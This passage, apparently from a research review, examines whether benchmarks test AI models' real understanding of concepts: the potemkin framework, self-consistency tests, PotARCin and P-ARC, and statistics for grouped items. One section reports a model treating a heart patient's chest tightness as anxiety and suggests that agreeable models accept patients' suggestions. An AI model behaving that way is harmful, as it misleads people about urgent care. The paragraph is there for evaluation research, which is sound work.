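Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as poems and definitions. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1} that assigns 1 to strings it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation that people have, including the mistaken ones. The researchers think this set is small because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

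A keystone is a minimal set of strings S such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who gets everything in the keystone right must have the correct interpretation. As an invented example, suppose people only ever have the first four of these rules for haikus.

| Rule | 5-7-5, about a frog | 6-6-5, about a frog | 5-7-5, about a tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
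| Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct) | valid | not valid | valid |
| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | not valid | not valid | not valid |
| Any three lines | valid | valid | valid |
| Any three lines with 17 syllables in total | valid | valid | valid |
| Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, but never about machines | valid | not valid | not valid |

The two frog poems form a keystone for people. The first rules out 5-8-5, and the second rules out the two looser rules. But a model with the last rule would also judge both poems correctly, then wrongly reject the poem about a tractor. It would have potemkin understanding, meaning its interpretation agrees with f\* on the whole keystone but differs elsewhere. Each string on which they differ is a potemkin.

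Mancoridis and colleagues therefore say that human exams are valid tests for models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models might have, is the same as F_h. It would be enough for F_l to contain nothing outside F_h. If F_l contains other interpretations, a high exam score still predicts a high score on similar exam questions, for the i.i.d. reasons given earlier, but it does not show that the model can use the concept elsewhere.

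The framework does not allow for slips. A person who knows the 5-7-5 rule may still miscount the syllables in a line, but under the framework, a function that misclassifies the line is a different interpretation of the concept. Researchers who apply it to real answers therefore count slips as gaps in understanding.

### The benchmark

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues used a definition as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models to define each concept and judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct.

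The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. In classification, they decided whether a given example was an instance of the concept. In generation, they wrote an instance that met extra conditions, such as involving friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In editing, they changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one, such as by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

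The potemkin rate covers only concepts that a model had defined correctly. It was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing, but the classification rate is on a different scale. A model that guesses gets half of the classification questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make guessing equal 1. The models therefore got about 27% of the classification answers wrong, compared with 40% on each of the other two tasks, where the potemkin rate is the ordinary error rate.

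*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the doubling makes the numbers bigger and harder to interpret. This is fair for classification, but the post also halves the other two rates, which makes the models appear to fail half as often at generation and editing as they did. The version that Mancoridis and colleagues published in the conference proceedings gives a lower classification rate of 0.44, which seems to be a misprint, because every model in the same table has a rate of at least 0.47.

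The following error rates, in per cent, are averages over the seven models, with the doubling removed.

| Concepts | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |

Game theory accounts for 630 of the 791 editing answers, so it largely determines the overall editing rate. If the three subjects counted equally, that rate would be about 35%.

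In game theory, the models were much better at recognising instances than at producing them, perhaps because of the extra conditions. One task was to invent a game with a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose at random and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The task also fixed the probability p with which Player 1 takes the first of two actions. In such an equilibrium, Player 2 must do equally well from either of its own actions, so the model had to find payoffs that satisfy

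pa + (1 − p)b = pc + (1 − p)d,

where a and b are Player 2's payoffs from one action, and c and d are its payoffs from the other. A student could understand the concept and still get this wrong. Other tasks required every number in the game to be different, so a perfectly good instance with a repeated number would presumably count as a failure.

The pattern was the opposite for psychological biases. The models could usually write an example that showed two biases and avoided a third, but had more trouble judging whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a given bias. Three psychologists set the answer key by majority vote, but these judgments are often debatable, such as whether someone upset about a secretive girlfriend is showing "naive cynicism". Some of the models' errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements.

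The literary results are harder to dismiss, though several of those concepts, including the haiku and the slant rhyme, depend on syllables or sounds. Models may have trouble counting syllables for much the same reason they miscount the letters in "strawberry". The benchmark is good evidence that these models could define a concept correctly and still misuse it, but the rates probably overstate how often the concept itself was the problem. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

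### Can people use what they can define?

The LessWrong post also disputes the premise about people, pointing out that students can memorise a definition without understanding it. Many mathematics students, for example, can state the definition of a function but rely on remembered graphs and formulas to decide whether something is a function, and get it wrong. By the benchmark's standard, these students have potemkin understanding.

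Psychologists who study how people learn concepts often use a different test. Williams and Roop (2025), in *Instruction consisting of a rule and set of examples and nonexamples*, define conceptual learning as telling new examples from non-examples and generalising to new examples, so reciting the rule is not enough.

People also often fail to apply a method they have learned to a new problem of the same kind, which psychologists call the inert knowledge problem. According to *Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation*, learners can typically solve the new problem once someone asks them how it relates to the earlier ones, so their main difficulty is seeing that the method applies. This is a weaker parallel because the potemkin benchmark names the concept in the question, which should remove most of that difficulty.

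The researchers did not give the benchmark to people, so the study doesn't show whether people would do as badly as the models. They argue that the models made mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, and they print examples. But they picked the examples to illustrate such mistakes, so the examples can't show how common the mistakes are. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against holding models to standards that people would not meet either, and without human scores we can't tell how far this benchmark does that. Researchers could find out by giving the same questions to people who can define each concept.

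In case a definition alone was a poor choice of keystone, Mancoridis and colleagues also simulated larger keystones, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They counted a model as understanding the concept only if it got ten further classification questions right. Averaged over the concepts, the share that passed rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four added questions. They call this gain modest, but ten out of ten is a strict standard. A solver that gets each question right 90% of the time would pass only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

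### Similar gaps in other tests

Later studies have found similar gaps between stating something and using it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models recognise what a character knows or believes with how well they use this to predict or judge the character's behaviour. On the SimpleToM test, a Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4% of the time but got only 27.5% of the applied questions right. On a second test the gaps were at most 8.5 points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better at one kind of applied question than at recognition. Prompting closed part of the gap. A model's failure to apply what it has just stated therefore seems to depend heavily on the task, and isn't always a fixed limit on what the model can do.

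Models that write good definitions can also fail to notice what is missing from bad ones. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that every tested model missed the faults in 69 altered definitions. One described a "conversational" system as one in which "the interaction resembles a human dialog", leaving out that the interaction must be between the user and the system. The study acknowledges that people would also find such omissions hard to spot.

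### Models that grade themselves

For the potemkin benchmark, the researchers had to prepare separate answer keys and grading methods for each subject. They also devised automatic tests in which a model judges its own work. They added two reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, for a total of nine models.

In the simpler test, each model generated five instances and five non-instances of every concept, then classified each one in a separate query. If a model offers "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme and later classifies the pair as a non-instance, it has contradicted itself. This happened in about 11% of cases, a rate the researchers double to give an "incoherence" score of 0.22. Scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. At least some of the failures on the benchmark may therefore come from models applying a concept differently on different occasions. Such a model has no single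 interpretation f, so the framework describes it poorly.

Similarly, Zamary, Rawson and Dunlosky (2016) found in *How accurately can students evaluate the quality of self-generated examples* that students were poor judges of their own examples of concepts, and that feedback did not help.

The second test starts from exam questions in MMLU, a widely used benchmark. When a model answers one correctly, it writes five more questions on the same concept and answers them. It also writes a subtly wrong version of each answer, so that it can't pass by approving everything. It then grades all the answers without being told which are which. The grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time, which gives a doubled rate of 0.62.

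Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the potemkin rate. An unexpected grade means the model made a mistake either in writing the answer or in grading it, but wrong answers that the model approves are not counted. In their example, a model says that two people are third cousins if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers. This is correct, but the model then marks it wrong.

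The argument gives a lower bound on mistakes in general, but not all mistakes are conceptual. The grading prompt required the model to approve an answer only if the reasoning was also completely correct, so a small flaw in the explanation could produce an unexpected grade. The grade could also be unexpected if an answer meant to be wrong turned out to be right.

The two tests also rank the models very differently. Gemini 2.0 contradicted itself on only about 5% of its own examples but had the worst rate on the second test, 0.86. Claude 3.5 had the second-worst incoherence score but the best rate on the second test, 0.36. Both results may be right, since the tests use different materials, but in that case neither score measures a model's general grasp of concepts.

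### Consistency and medical mistakes

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended self-grading to 12 tests, 491 concepts and 10 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In some tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that a different option becomes correct, then has to choose that option. In others, it writes an answer with sound, faulty or incomplete reasoning, then judges the answer. In still others, it lists examples or properties of a concept, then checks the list.

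Guessing produces more agreement on some tests than on others, so the researchers corrected each score for the agreement expected from guessing, using the same formula as Cohen's kappa. A corrected score (C) of 1 means perfect consistency and 0 means chance. On average, the models scored 0.89 when judging their own valid examples and 0.67 when judging their own invalid ones. When the models had deliberately given incomplete reasoning, they recognised it as incomplete only 46% of the time, for a score of −0.08.

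Mancoridis and Hitzig then asked whether consistent models are safer. They used 215 mistakes that models had made in medical conversations and that physicians had confirmed. In one, a patient with heart disease reported chest tightness and asked whether it was anxiety. The model focused on anxiety and advised emergency care only if certain symptoms appeared. For each of 49 medical concepts, they measured how often each model repeated such mistakes.

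More consistent models repeated more mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on medical exam questions. An increase of 0.21 in C, one standard deviation in the data, was associated with about 26% higher odds of repeating a mistake. The evidence is not strong, because most of the variation is between models and there were only about ten of them. The p-value was 0.036 when the researchers accounted for the correlation between a model's results on different concepts. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept.

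The result also depends on the test of incomplete reasoning. Without it, the estimated effect falls by 45% and is no longer significant under the stricter analysis. The prompt's example of incomplete reasoning asks which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime and gives the answer "11 is the only one that isn't divisible by 2 or 3". This reasoning is complete, because any whole number from 2 to 24 that is not divisible by 2 or 3 is prime, but Mancoridis and Hitzig think it also needs a check for divisibility by 5. A model that judged it complete would therefore count as inconsistent. If stronger models tend to give complete reasoning even when asked for incomplete reasoning, and then judge it complete, they will look inconsistent because they are good at the subject.

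A tendency to say yes could also explain the link with mistakes. In all ten of the tests with a yes-or-no verdict, "yes" is the consistent answer, even when the question is whether an example is invalid, so a model that always said yes would get a perfect score. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency. An agreeable model might also be quicker to accept a patient's suggestion that chest pain is only anxiety, which would produce the link even if concepts played no role. A tester could check this by wording half of the questions so that the consistent answer is "no". The 2025 incoherence test in effect did this already, because half of its items were non-instances.

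Even if the link with mistakes turns out to be an artefact, consistency is weak evidence of understanding. A model that applies a 5-8-5 syllable rule to haikus, both when writing them and when judging them, will label its own poems correct and be consistently wrong. Inconsistency is more informative, since two conflicting verdicts on the same poem cannot both be right. To find a consistent misunderstanding, a tester needs an answer key that does not come from the model. Such a key is easier to provide for grid puzzles, where PotARCin compares stating a rule with using it.

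## Five uses of one rule: the PotARCin benchmark

Someone who has worked out the rule of an ARC task should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid. In September 2026, Claas Beger, Ryan Yi and Melanie Mitchell released *PotARCin*, a benchmark that keeps the rule of each task fixed and changes how the model has to use it. They adapted four of the five uses from the potemkin benchmark by Mancoridis and colleagues. A model has to infer an ARC rule from a few demonstrations, whereas it can memorise the definition of a named concept such as the haiku.

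### One task, five uses

Task a85d4709 from the original ARC uses three-by-three grids. Each row of the input contains one grey cell, and its position sets the colour of the whole row in the output. Suppose grey on the left gives red, in the middle yellow and on the right green. If the grey cells, from top to bottom, are at the right, left and middle, the output rows are green, red and yellow.

PotARCin gives a model the same demonstrations as the standard test, but sets five tasks other than producing the output for a new input.

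| Use | What the model has to do | A right answer for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a Python program that applies the rule to any input | A program that finds the grey cell in each row and colours the row to match |
| Classification | Judge whether each of five new pairs follows the rule | "No" to a pair with grey on the left and a green row |
| Constrained generation | Invent a new pair that follows the rule | Grey at left, left, right; rows red, red, green |
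| Editing | Repair a pair that breaks the rule | Given grey at right, left, middle and rows green, green, yellow: turn the second row red |
| Inversion | Find an input for a given output | Given rows green, green, red: grey at right, right, left |

Some of these have more than one right answer. In the editing example, the model could instead move the second grey cell to the right. The repaired grids are supposed to stay close to the faulty ones, but up to 70% of the cells in each grid may change, so a model can sometimes pass by writing a mostly new pair without finding the fault.

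Inversion can also be easier than it sounds. If a rule deletes every red object, the target output is itself a valid input, because it has no red objects to delete. *PotARCin* notes that models often pass inversion and constrained generation by producing the simplest valid grids.

Each question goes to the model in a fresh session, so the model has to infer the rule again every time. A failure may mean that it could not use the rule in that way, or that it inferred a different rule in that session.

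### Generators and verifiers

Each task has two programs that allow automatic scoring. A generator produces new pairs that follow the rule, and a verifier turns any input into the output the rule requires. To score a pair the model invented, for example, the researchers run the verifier on the model's input and compare the result with the model's output.

PotARCin's generators come from Moffitt's *ARC-GEN* (2025), which covers all 400 training tasks of the original ARC. One of these tasks shows three pink rectangles, some with holes, and the solver has to draw a green border around each and fill the holes with yellow. The generator picks random positions and sizes, picks again if the rectangles overlap, and then draws the input and output together. Moffitt found that writing a generator is usually easier than writing a program that solves the task, because the generator already has the position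 of every object.

A careless generator might cover only the easy cases, such as rectangles without holes. To prevent this, Moffitt found settings that make each generator reproduce the task's original pairs. Beger, Yi and Mitchell still modified 110 of the generators so that they would reproduce those pairs. They collected verifiers from an earlier project, RE-ARC, and from a Google contest for the shortest programs that solve ARC tasks. They accepted a verifier only if it got every test pair right, and wrote their own for the six tasks that this left without one.

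A generator can also be too broad. RE-ARC's generator for the task with grey cells makes wider grids, divides each row into three regions and colours the row by the region that contains the odd cell. That rule fits the demonstrations, but a solver has little reason to guess it. The ARC-GEN version makes only three-by-three grids with one grey cell per row, so only 27 inputs are possible.

When the researchers ran the models' programs on RE-ARC's broader pairs, only about 3% passed. This is weak evidence about the models, because Moffitt had run reference programs from another project, BARC, and found that all of them worked on ARC-GEN's pairs but only 3.7% worked on RE-ARC's.

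### Five ways to make a wrong pair

Classification and editing need pairs that break the rule but look plausible. The examples below are invented. All but the second use the input with grey at right, left and middle. The correct output for that input has green, red and yellow rows.

| Method | How the researchers make the pair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instance mismatch | Give the input a similar output that belongs to a different input | Rows green, red, red |
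| Retrieval | Take a pair from another task with a similar rule | Grey cells that colour columns instead of rows |
| Human error | Use a wrong answer that a person gave | Rows green, yellow, red, from someone who mixed up two colours |
| Corrupted verifier | Delete part of the verifier and run what remains | Every row red, because the program no longer checks the position |
| Colour flip | Recolour one cell and any touching cells of the same colour | Rows blue, red, yellow |

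The researchers then run the intact verifier to confirm that the pair breaks the rule. The editing test uses only the last three methods.

The human errors on the public tasks come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2025), which collected attempts at ARC tasks from more than 1,700 people. These were generally the hardest wrong pairs for models to reject. GPT-5.4 accepted 8% of them, compared with 2% to 7% of the other kinds of wrong pair, and MiniMax M2.5 accepted 31%. On a set of new tasks, the five models accepted 47% to 71% of the human errors.

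*PotARCin* suggests that people's errors are hard to spot because they come from subtle slips or from a related but incorrect version of the rule. But a person may also have followed a different rule that fits every demonstration. A model that accepts such an answer departs from the intended rule but contradicts nothing it was shown. The paper acknowledges that classification tests only whether a model follows the benchmark's own rule. Raters could estimate how much this matters by checking how many of the human errors that models accepted follow from another rule that fits the demonstrations.

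### Results on the public tasks

The researchers ran five models twice on all 400 training tasks, generally at low reasoning effort to limit the cost. Full-task accuracy is the share of tasks on which a model passes all five uses. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Output grid | Definition | Classification | Generation | Editing | Inversion | Full task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 88.0 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 58.2 |
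| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 66.8 | 71.5 | 78.9 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 83.8 | 77.2 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 46.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 56.6 | 42.4 | 64.6 | 68.6 | 76.6 | 20.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 63.5 | 71.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 38.6 |

Kimi had the lowest score on the standard test, nearly ten points below MiniMax, but its full-task accuracy was almost twice MiniMax's. Kimi did better than MiniMax on all five uses, so the reversal does not depend on how we weight them. It is also too large to be luck, even if we count each task once instead of twice. Gemini and Claude were within two points of each other on the standard test, but Gemini's full-task accuracy was about 21 points higher. A tester who looked only at output grids would have missed both differences.

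The scores for the separate uses are harder to compare with each other. For definition, a program has to produce the right grid for roughly 300 inputs, and one mistake fails it, whereas inversion requires a single correct grid. Definition may therefore look harder than inversion partly because the researchers check it more thoroughly. Classification requires five correct judgments in a row, so Claude failed 28.5% of the classification tests although it misjudged about 7% of the individual pairs.

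In 84% of the definition failures, the program ran but returned at least one wrong grid. *PotARCin* counts all of these as cases of the wrong rule, even if the program used the right rule but had a bug, such as stopping one column too early.

The researchers also checked whether models were reproducing stored ARC-GEN pairs instead of inventing their own. Rejecting exact matches lowered the scores for constrained generation by 3 to 8 points. This check is too strict for the task with grey cells, where the roughly 250 stored pairs probably include nearly all of the 27 possible ones, so a correct pair that a model invented itself would almost always count as a match.

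Without a thinking budget, Claude's full-task accuracy fell from 37.6% to 21.8%, and it did worse on all five uses. More reasoning effort might well raise the scores in the table, so they are not upper limits for these models or for the stronger ones of late 2026.

### How much of the drop is arithmetic

Full-task accuracy was 25 to 52 points below output-grid accuracy, but passing five tests is harder than passing one even if every test is equally easy. To allow for this, the researchers calculated an independence baseline, the product of the five separate pass rates. For GPT-5.4, it is

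0.736 × 0.838 × 0.772 × 0.840 × 0.851 = 0.340.

If success on each use were independent of the others, GPT-5.4 would pass all five on 34% of the tasks. It passed all five on 46.6%, and every model exceeded its expected rate under independence, by 7 to 19 points. The failures therefore cluster on certain tasks, as we would expect when some tasks are harder than others. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, the share of tasks on which a model passed all five uses would equal its lowest score on any one use, 73.6% for GPT-5.4.

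The baseline takes the five scores as given, so it does not show whether the new uses are harder than the standard test. We can check this roughly by calculating how often a model would pass five independent tests if it passed each at its output-grid rate.

| Model | Output-grid rate to the fifth power | Actual full-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% | 38% |
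| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 47% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21% | 21% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10% | 39% |

For three of the models, multiplication alone would produce a drop of about the observed size. Claude did worse than this, mainly because of definition and classification. Kimi did far better, which suggests that something specific to the standard test lowered its score there. The comparison favors the models, because five output grids for the same task would also tend to succeed or fail together, so a model would probably get all five right more often than the middle column implies.

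Testers could settle this by asking for five output grids per task. *ConceptARC at Scale* used ten test inputs per task and found that a model that solves one input often fails another. A large part of the drop in full-task accuracy could therefore come from asking more questions, whatever their form.

### Different uses or more repeats

The researchers addressed part of this problem by comparing five different uses with five repeats of one use. They took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything, excluding tasks with trivially simple programs, and repeated each use ten times. Five different uses exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for a single use sampled five times, averaged over the uses. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points.

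*PotARCin* concludes that testers catch more failures by spreading a fixed budget over several uses. But we should expect a difference in this direction whenever the uses differ in difficulty. Let q₁ to q₅ be the chances that a model fails each use on a given task, and suppose that its answers are independent. The chance that it passes five different uses is

(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)(1 − q₄)(1 − q₅),

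and the chance that it passes five repeats of one use, averaged over the uses, is

[(1 − q₁)⁵ + (1 − q₂)⁵ + (1 − q₃)⁵ + (1 − q₄)⁵ + (1 − q₅)⁵]/5.

The product is never larger than the average, and the two are equal only if all five chances are the same. For example, a model that fails each use 10% of the time fails at least once in 41% of trials under either plan. If it fails one use half the time and never fails the others, testing five different uses exposes a failure in 50% of trials, while repeating one use exposes a failure in 19% on average.

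The experiment therefore measures how unevenly GPT-5.4's failures are spread over the uses. Much of the unevenness came from constrained generation. Without it, the figures were nearly equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%. Repeating constrained generation alone exposed more failures than five different uses did, so a tester who only wanted to find failures in GPT-5.4 would have done best to keep asking for new pairs. Testing different uses is still better for finding which ones a model has trouble with.

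### New samples of the same tasks

In another experiment on the 20 tasks, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 ten new sets of questions per task. They kept its original program and tested it on more grids. GPT-5.4 failed at least one of the ten sets on 15 of the 20 tasks, although it had passed all five uses on each of them before.

That count makes the model look less reliable than it was. A solver that passes 95% of sets still has a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten. GPT-5.4 passed 70% of the sets on average. If it had been equally reliable on every task, it would have had about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of passing all ten sets on any given task, and would probably have done so on one task at most. It did so on five, so it seems to have been reliable on some tasks and erratic on others.

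Some decline was also likely because the researchers had chosen tasks that GPT-5.4 passed the first time, and some of those passes were lucky. In the main evaluation, it passed 185 tasks in the first run and only 146 of those (79%) in the second. In the equal-budget trials, which reused the same random seed, it passed all five uses 74.5% of the time. With new questions, this rate fell only to 70%, so much of the unreliability probably comes from variation between the model's answers rather than from the new grids.

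The programs GPT-5.4 wrote to express the rules were much more reliable. Once a program had passed, it never failed in further testing on up to 10,000 additional grids from the generator.

### When a model contradicts its own program

Since the definition is a program, the researchers could run it and compare the result with the model's other answers. Programs that solved the demonstrations and the original test input agreed with the model's other answers 99.1% of the time when those answers were right, but only 21.1% of the time when they were wrong. *PotARCin* presents this as direct evidence that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly.

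The 21.1% is less informative than it looks, because selecting the wrong answers almost guarantees a low figure. If the program is correct on every grid, it classifies every pair as the answer key does, so it matches all of the model's right classifications and none of its wrong ones. The two figures would then be 100% and 0% however the model arrived at its answers, even if the model made only one careless slip in a thousand.

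A model's program can agree with its wrong answers when the program passed the few original examples but fails on other grids. In constrained generation, it can also agree when the model copies a demonstration, which follows the rule but does not count as new. The paper's breakdown implies that programs agreed with about 5% of the wrong classifications, 37% of the wrong generated pairs and 52% of the wrong inversions. In the inversions where they agreed, the model's program turned its proposed input into the target output, but the verifier did not. The model was consistently following a rule that differed from the benchmark's on that grid.

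A better measure of inconsistency is how often a model with a correct program gets something else wrong. In the same breakdown, models with a correct program got about 7% of the pairs to classify, 16% of the generated pairs and 10% of the inversions wrong. The models are therefore inconsistent, but much less so than one might infer from the 21.1%.

The models also gave their other answers without access to their programs. GPT-5.4 might find the right rule in one session and a slightly different one in the next, much as o3 and the other models did on ConceptARC. A tester could show the model its own program before asking it to classify the pairs. If the errors disappeared, the model had been inferring the rule inconsistently. If they remained, it had trouble applying a rule it already had.

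### P-ARC: fifty new tasks

The public tasks favour the models. ARC Prize describes them as a "playground" for training, and developers have reportedly trained both o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 on them. Beger, Yi and Mitchell therefore made P-ARC, a set of 50 new handmade tasks, each with a generator and a verifier. A team member other than the author looked through at least 50 generated examples per task to confirm that they expressed the intended rule. *ARC-TGI* (Lehmann, Khushbakht and colleagues, 2026) also relies on people to validate generators for ARC tasks.

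| Model | Output grid | Definition | Inversion | Full task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 25 | 71 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45 | 12 | 50 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31 | 14 | 47 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 24 | 6 | 29 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17 | 10 | 47 | 2 |

These percentages come from two runs of 50 tasks, so Claude's 8% is eight successes in 100 attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. The full-task scores are too close to rank the models. Claude's clear lead on output grids may be partly due to extra computation, since it used about twice as many tokens as Gemini or GPT-5.4 on this set.

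Low scores on definition are enough to keep the full-task scores low, because a model must write a correct program to pass all five uses. Some classification scores are also hard to distinguish from guessing. A model that called every pair invalid would pass 16% of the classification tests, compared with 19% for Gemini and 14% for MiniMax.

The models may have done worse on P-ARC because they had not trained on its tasks, or because the tasks are harder. Several involve completing a sudoku, colouring a map or joining points by the shortest network of links, which is much more complex than colouring a row by the position of a grey cell. The researchers estimate that the set lies between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty, but they did not run a formal human study. They usually showed each task to two or three colleagues, allowed several attempts, and kept the task if at least one person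 solved it, so they could easily have kept tasks that most people would fail.

We also don't know how often people would pass all five uses on either set of tasks. Many people who understand a rule could not write it in Python, so a human study would have to let participants define it in words, and someone would have to turn each definition into a program or judge it by hand. The other four uses need no such change, because volunteers could classify, invent, repair and invert grids with the same coloured-square editor that people use for ordinary ARC tasks.

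The public release of PotARCin's *P-ARC* includes the answers and the source code of every generator and verifier, so the benchmark may not be new to later models.

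## How the cases compare: kinds of variation, scoring and inference

All eight cases keep one thing fixed and change another. They differ in what changes, who makes the changes, and whether people take the same test.

| Case | Held fixed | Varied | Who made the variations | Did people take the same test? | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same and different | Relation between the items | Colours, odours, icons, picture styles | Experimenters and drawing programs | On the SVRT problems | Share of right choices, or AUC |
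| Raven-style matrices (2022) | Sameness or progression | Attributes and layout of the figures | Researchers, by hand | No, only the standard RAVEN problems | Choice among candidate panels |
| Edited text questions | Most of the wording, or the method of solution | The deciding detail, the phrasing, or names and numbers | Experts by hand, and templates | Researchers did, on four contrast-set datasets | Share right, or every item in a set right |
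| Letter strings | A rule such as "next letter" | The alphabet and the form of the string | Researchers, partly by random shuffling | Yes | Match with the expected answer |
| ConceptARC | The concept | Rules and grids | Researchers by hand (2023), a program (2026) | On the 2023 tasks | Exact match of the whole grid |
| Rules behind ConceptARC answers | The task | Digits or pictures as input | Researchers, from existing tasks | On pictures only | Exact grid, plus raters' judgement of the rule |
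| Potemkin study | A named concept | Defining, classifying, generating, editing | Researchers | No | Error rate on concepts defined correctly |
| PotARCin | One ARC rule | Five uses of the rule | Programs | No | All five uses right |

Only the letter-string studies gave people and models the same varied problems throughout. Most other benchmarks also lack human scores. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 32.4% included a comparison with people.

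### Four kinds of variation

In one ConceptARC-100 task, the solver has to turn green every red marker inside a yellow rectangle. A tester could vary this task in four ways:

- **Surface:** move the rectangle or scatter the markers differently. A correct written method for the old grid still works on the new one.
- **Realisation of the concept:** ask the solver to delete everything outside a ring. This still depends on "inside", but the old method no longer works.
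- **Encoding:** show the same grid as punctuation marks instead of digits, or as a picture.
- **Use:** keep the rule, but ask whether a finished pair of grids follows it, or ask for a new pair.

A solver that fails on surface variations may never have learned the rule, or it may be slipping on routine steps such as arithmetic. If it fails only on new realisations, it has probably learned something narrower than the concept, as BERT did with negation. If its score drops when the encoding changes, this suggests that it has trouble reading the new form or that it relied on an incidental feature of the old one, such as the order of the colour codes. Failure on a new use is the hardest to interpret, because the new question often requires an extra skill, such as writing Python.

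Many tests change several things at once, as Odouard and Mitchell's handmade matrices did, so it is hard to tell which change caused a drop in performance.

The shuffled alphabets are hard to classify. The shuffle is a surface variation if the solver can read the next letter from the printed list, as Lewis and Mitchell argue, but it also adds a step to the method if the solver needs to count, as Webb and colleagues argue.

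### Error bars for related items

Variations of one task are not independent, so a score based on them is less precise than the number of items suggests. Suppose a test has n items, grouped into tasks of m items each, and the solver gets a share p of them right. If r is the correlation between the results on two items from the same task, the variance of the score is

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)r].

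Survey statisticians call the part in square brackets the design effect. Each item shares its task with m − 1 others, and each of those adds a covariance of r times p(1 − p). Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

A ConceptARC concept group has 30 test inputs, three in each of ten tasks. If results on inputs from the same task have a correlation of r = 0.5, the design effect is 2 and the effective sample size is 15. For a solver that scores 50%, the 95% margin of error then grows from about 18 points to about 25.

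More test inputs per task would not help much. With r = 0.5, ten tasks would be equivalent to at most 20 independent items (10/0.5), however many inputs each has, while thirty tasks with one input each would be equivalent to 30.

The value of r depends on the solver and the test, but published results give a rough idea. In *BDH-CQ*, Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) tested a small puzzle-solving model from the company Pathway on ConceptARC. With two attempts at each input, it solved 374 of the 480 test inputs, including all three inputs in 95 of the 160 tasks. These totals put r between 0.21 and 0.46, depending on how the other 89 successes were spread over the remaining 65 tasks.

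*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives examples from ordinary benchmarks. MGSM poses 250 school arithmetic problems in ten languages. Allowing for the grouping of each problem's ten versions raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which implies an r of about 0.28. On DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, the standard error tripled.

Even a small r matters when a generator makes hundreds of items from one original. *ASyMOB* (2025), a benchmark of symbolic mathematics, has 35,368 variants of 100 questions. After allowing for question difficulty and model strength, *ASyMOB* estimates that the variants are equivalent to about 1,440 independent questions, which makes the margin of error about 2.4 points instead of 0.5. By the formula above, that estimate corresponds to an r of only about 0.07.

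The adjusted margins are still too narrow when there are few items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests with known true accuracy. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. With small sets of grouped questions, intervals that used Miller's adjustment still contained it less than 95% of the time.

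For independent questions, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. If a model solves ten tasks out of ten, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the model could never fail. The Wilson interval gives a much more believable range of 72% to 100%.

Testers can also gain precision by comparing each original item with its own variation. Miller recommends this kind of pairing for comparing two models on the same questions, and the same algebra applies to one model on two versions of each question. If the two scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be for unrelated questions.

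Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *evalci* (2026) presents free software for these calculations and criticizes most researchers for still treating a score as an exact measurement.

### All-correct scores

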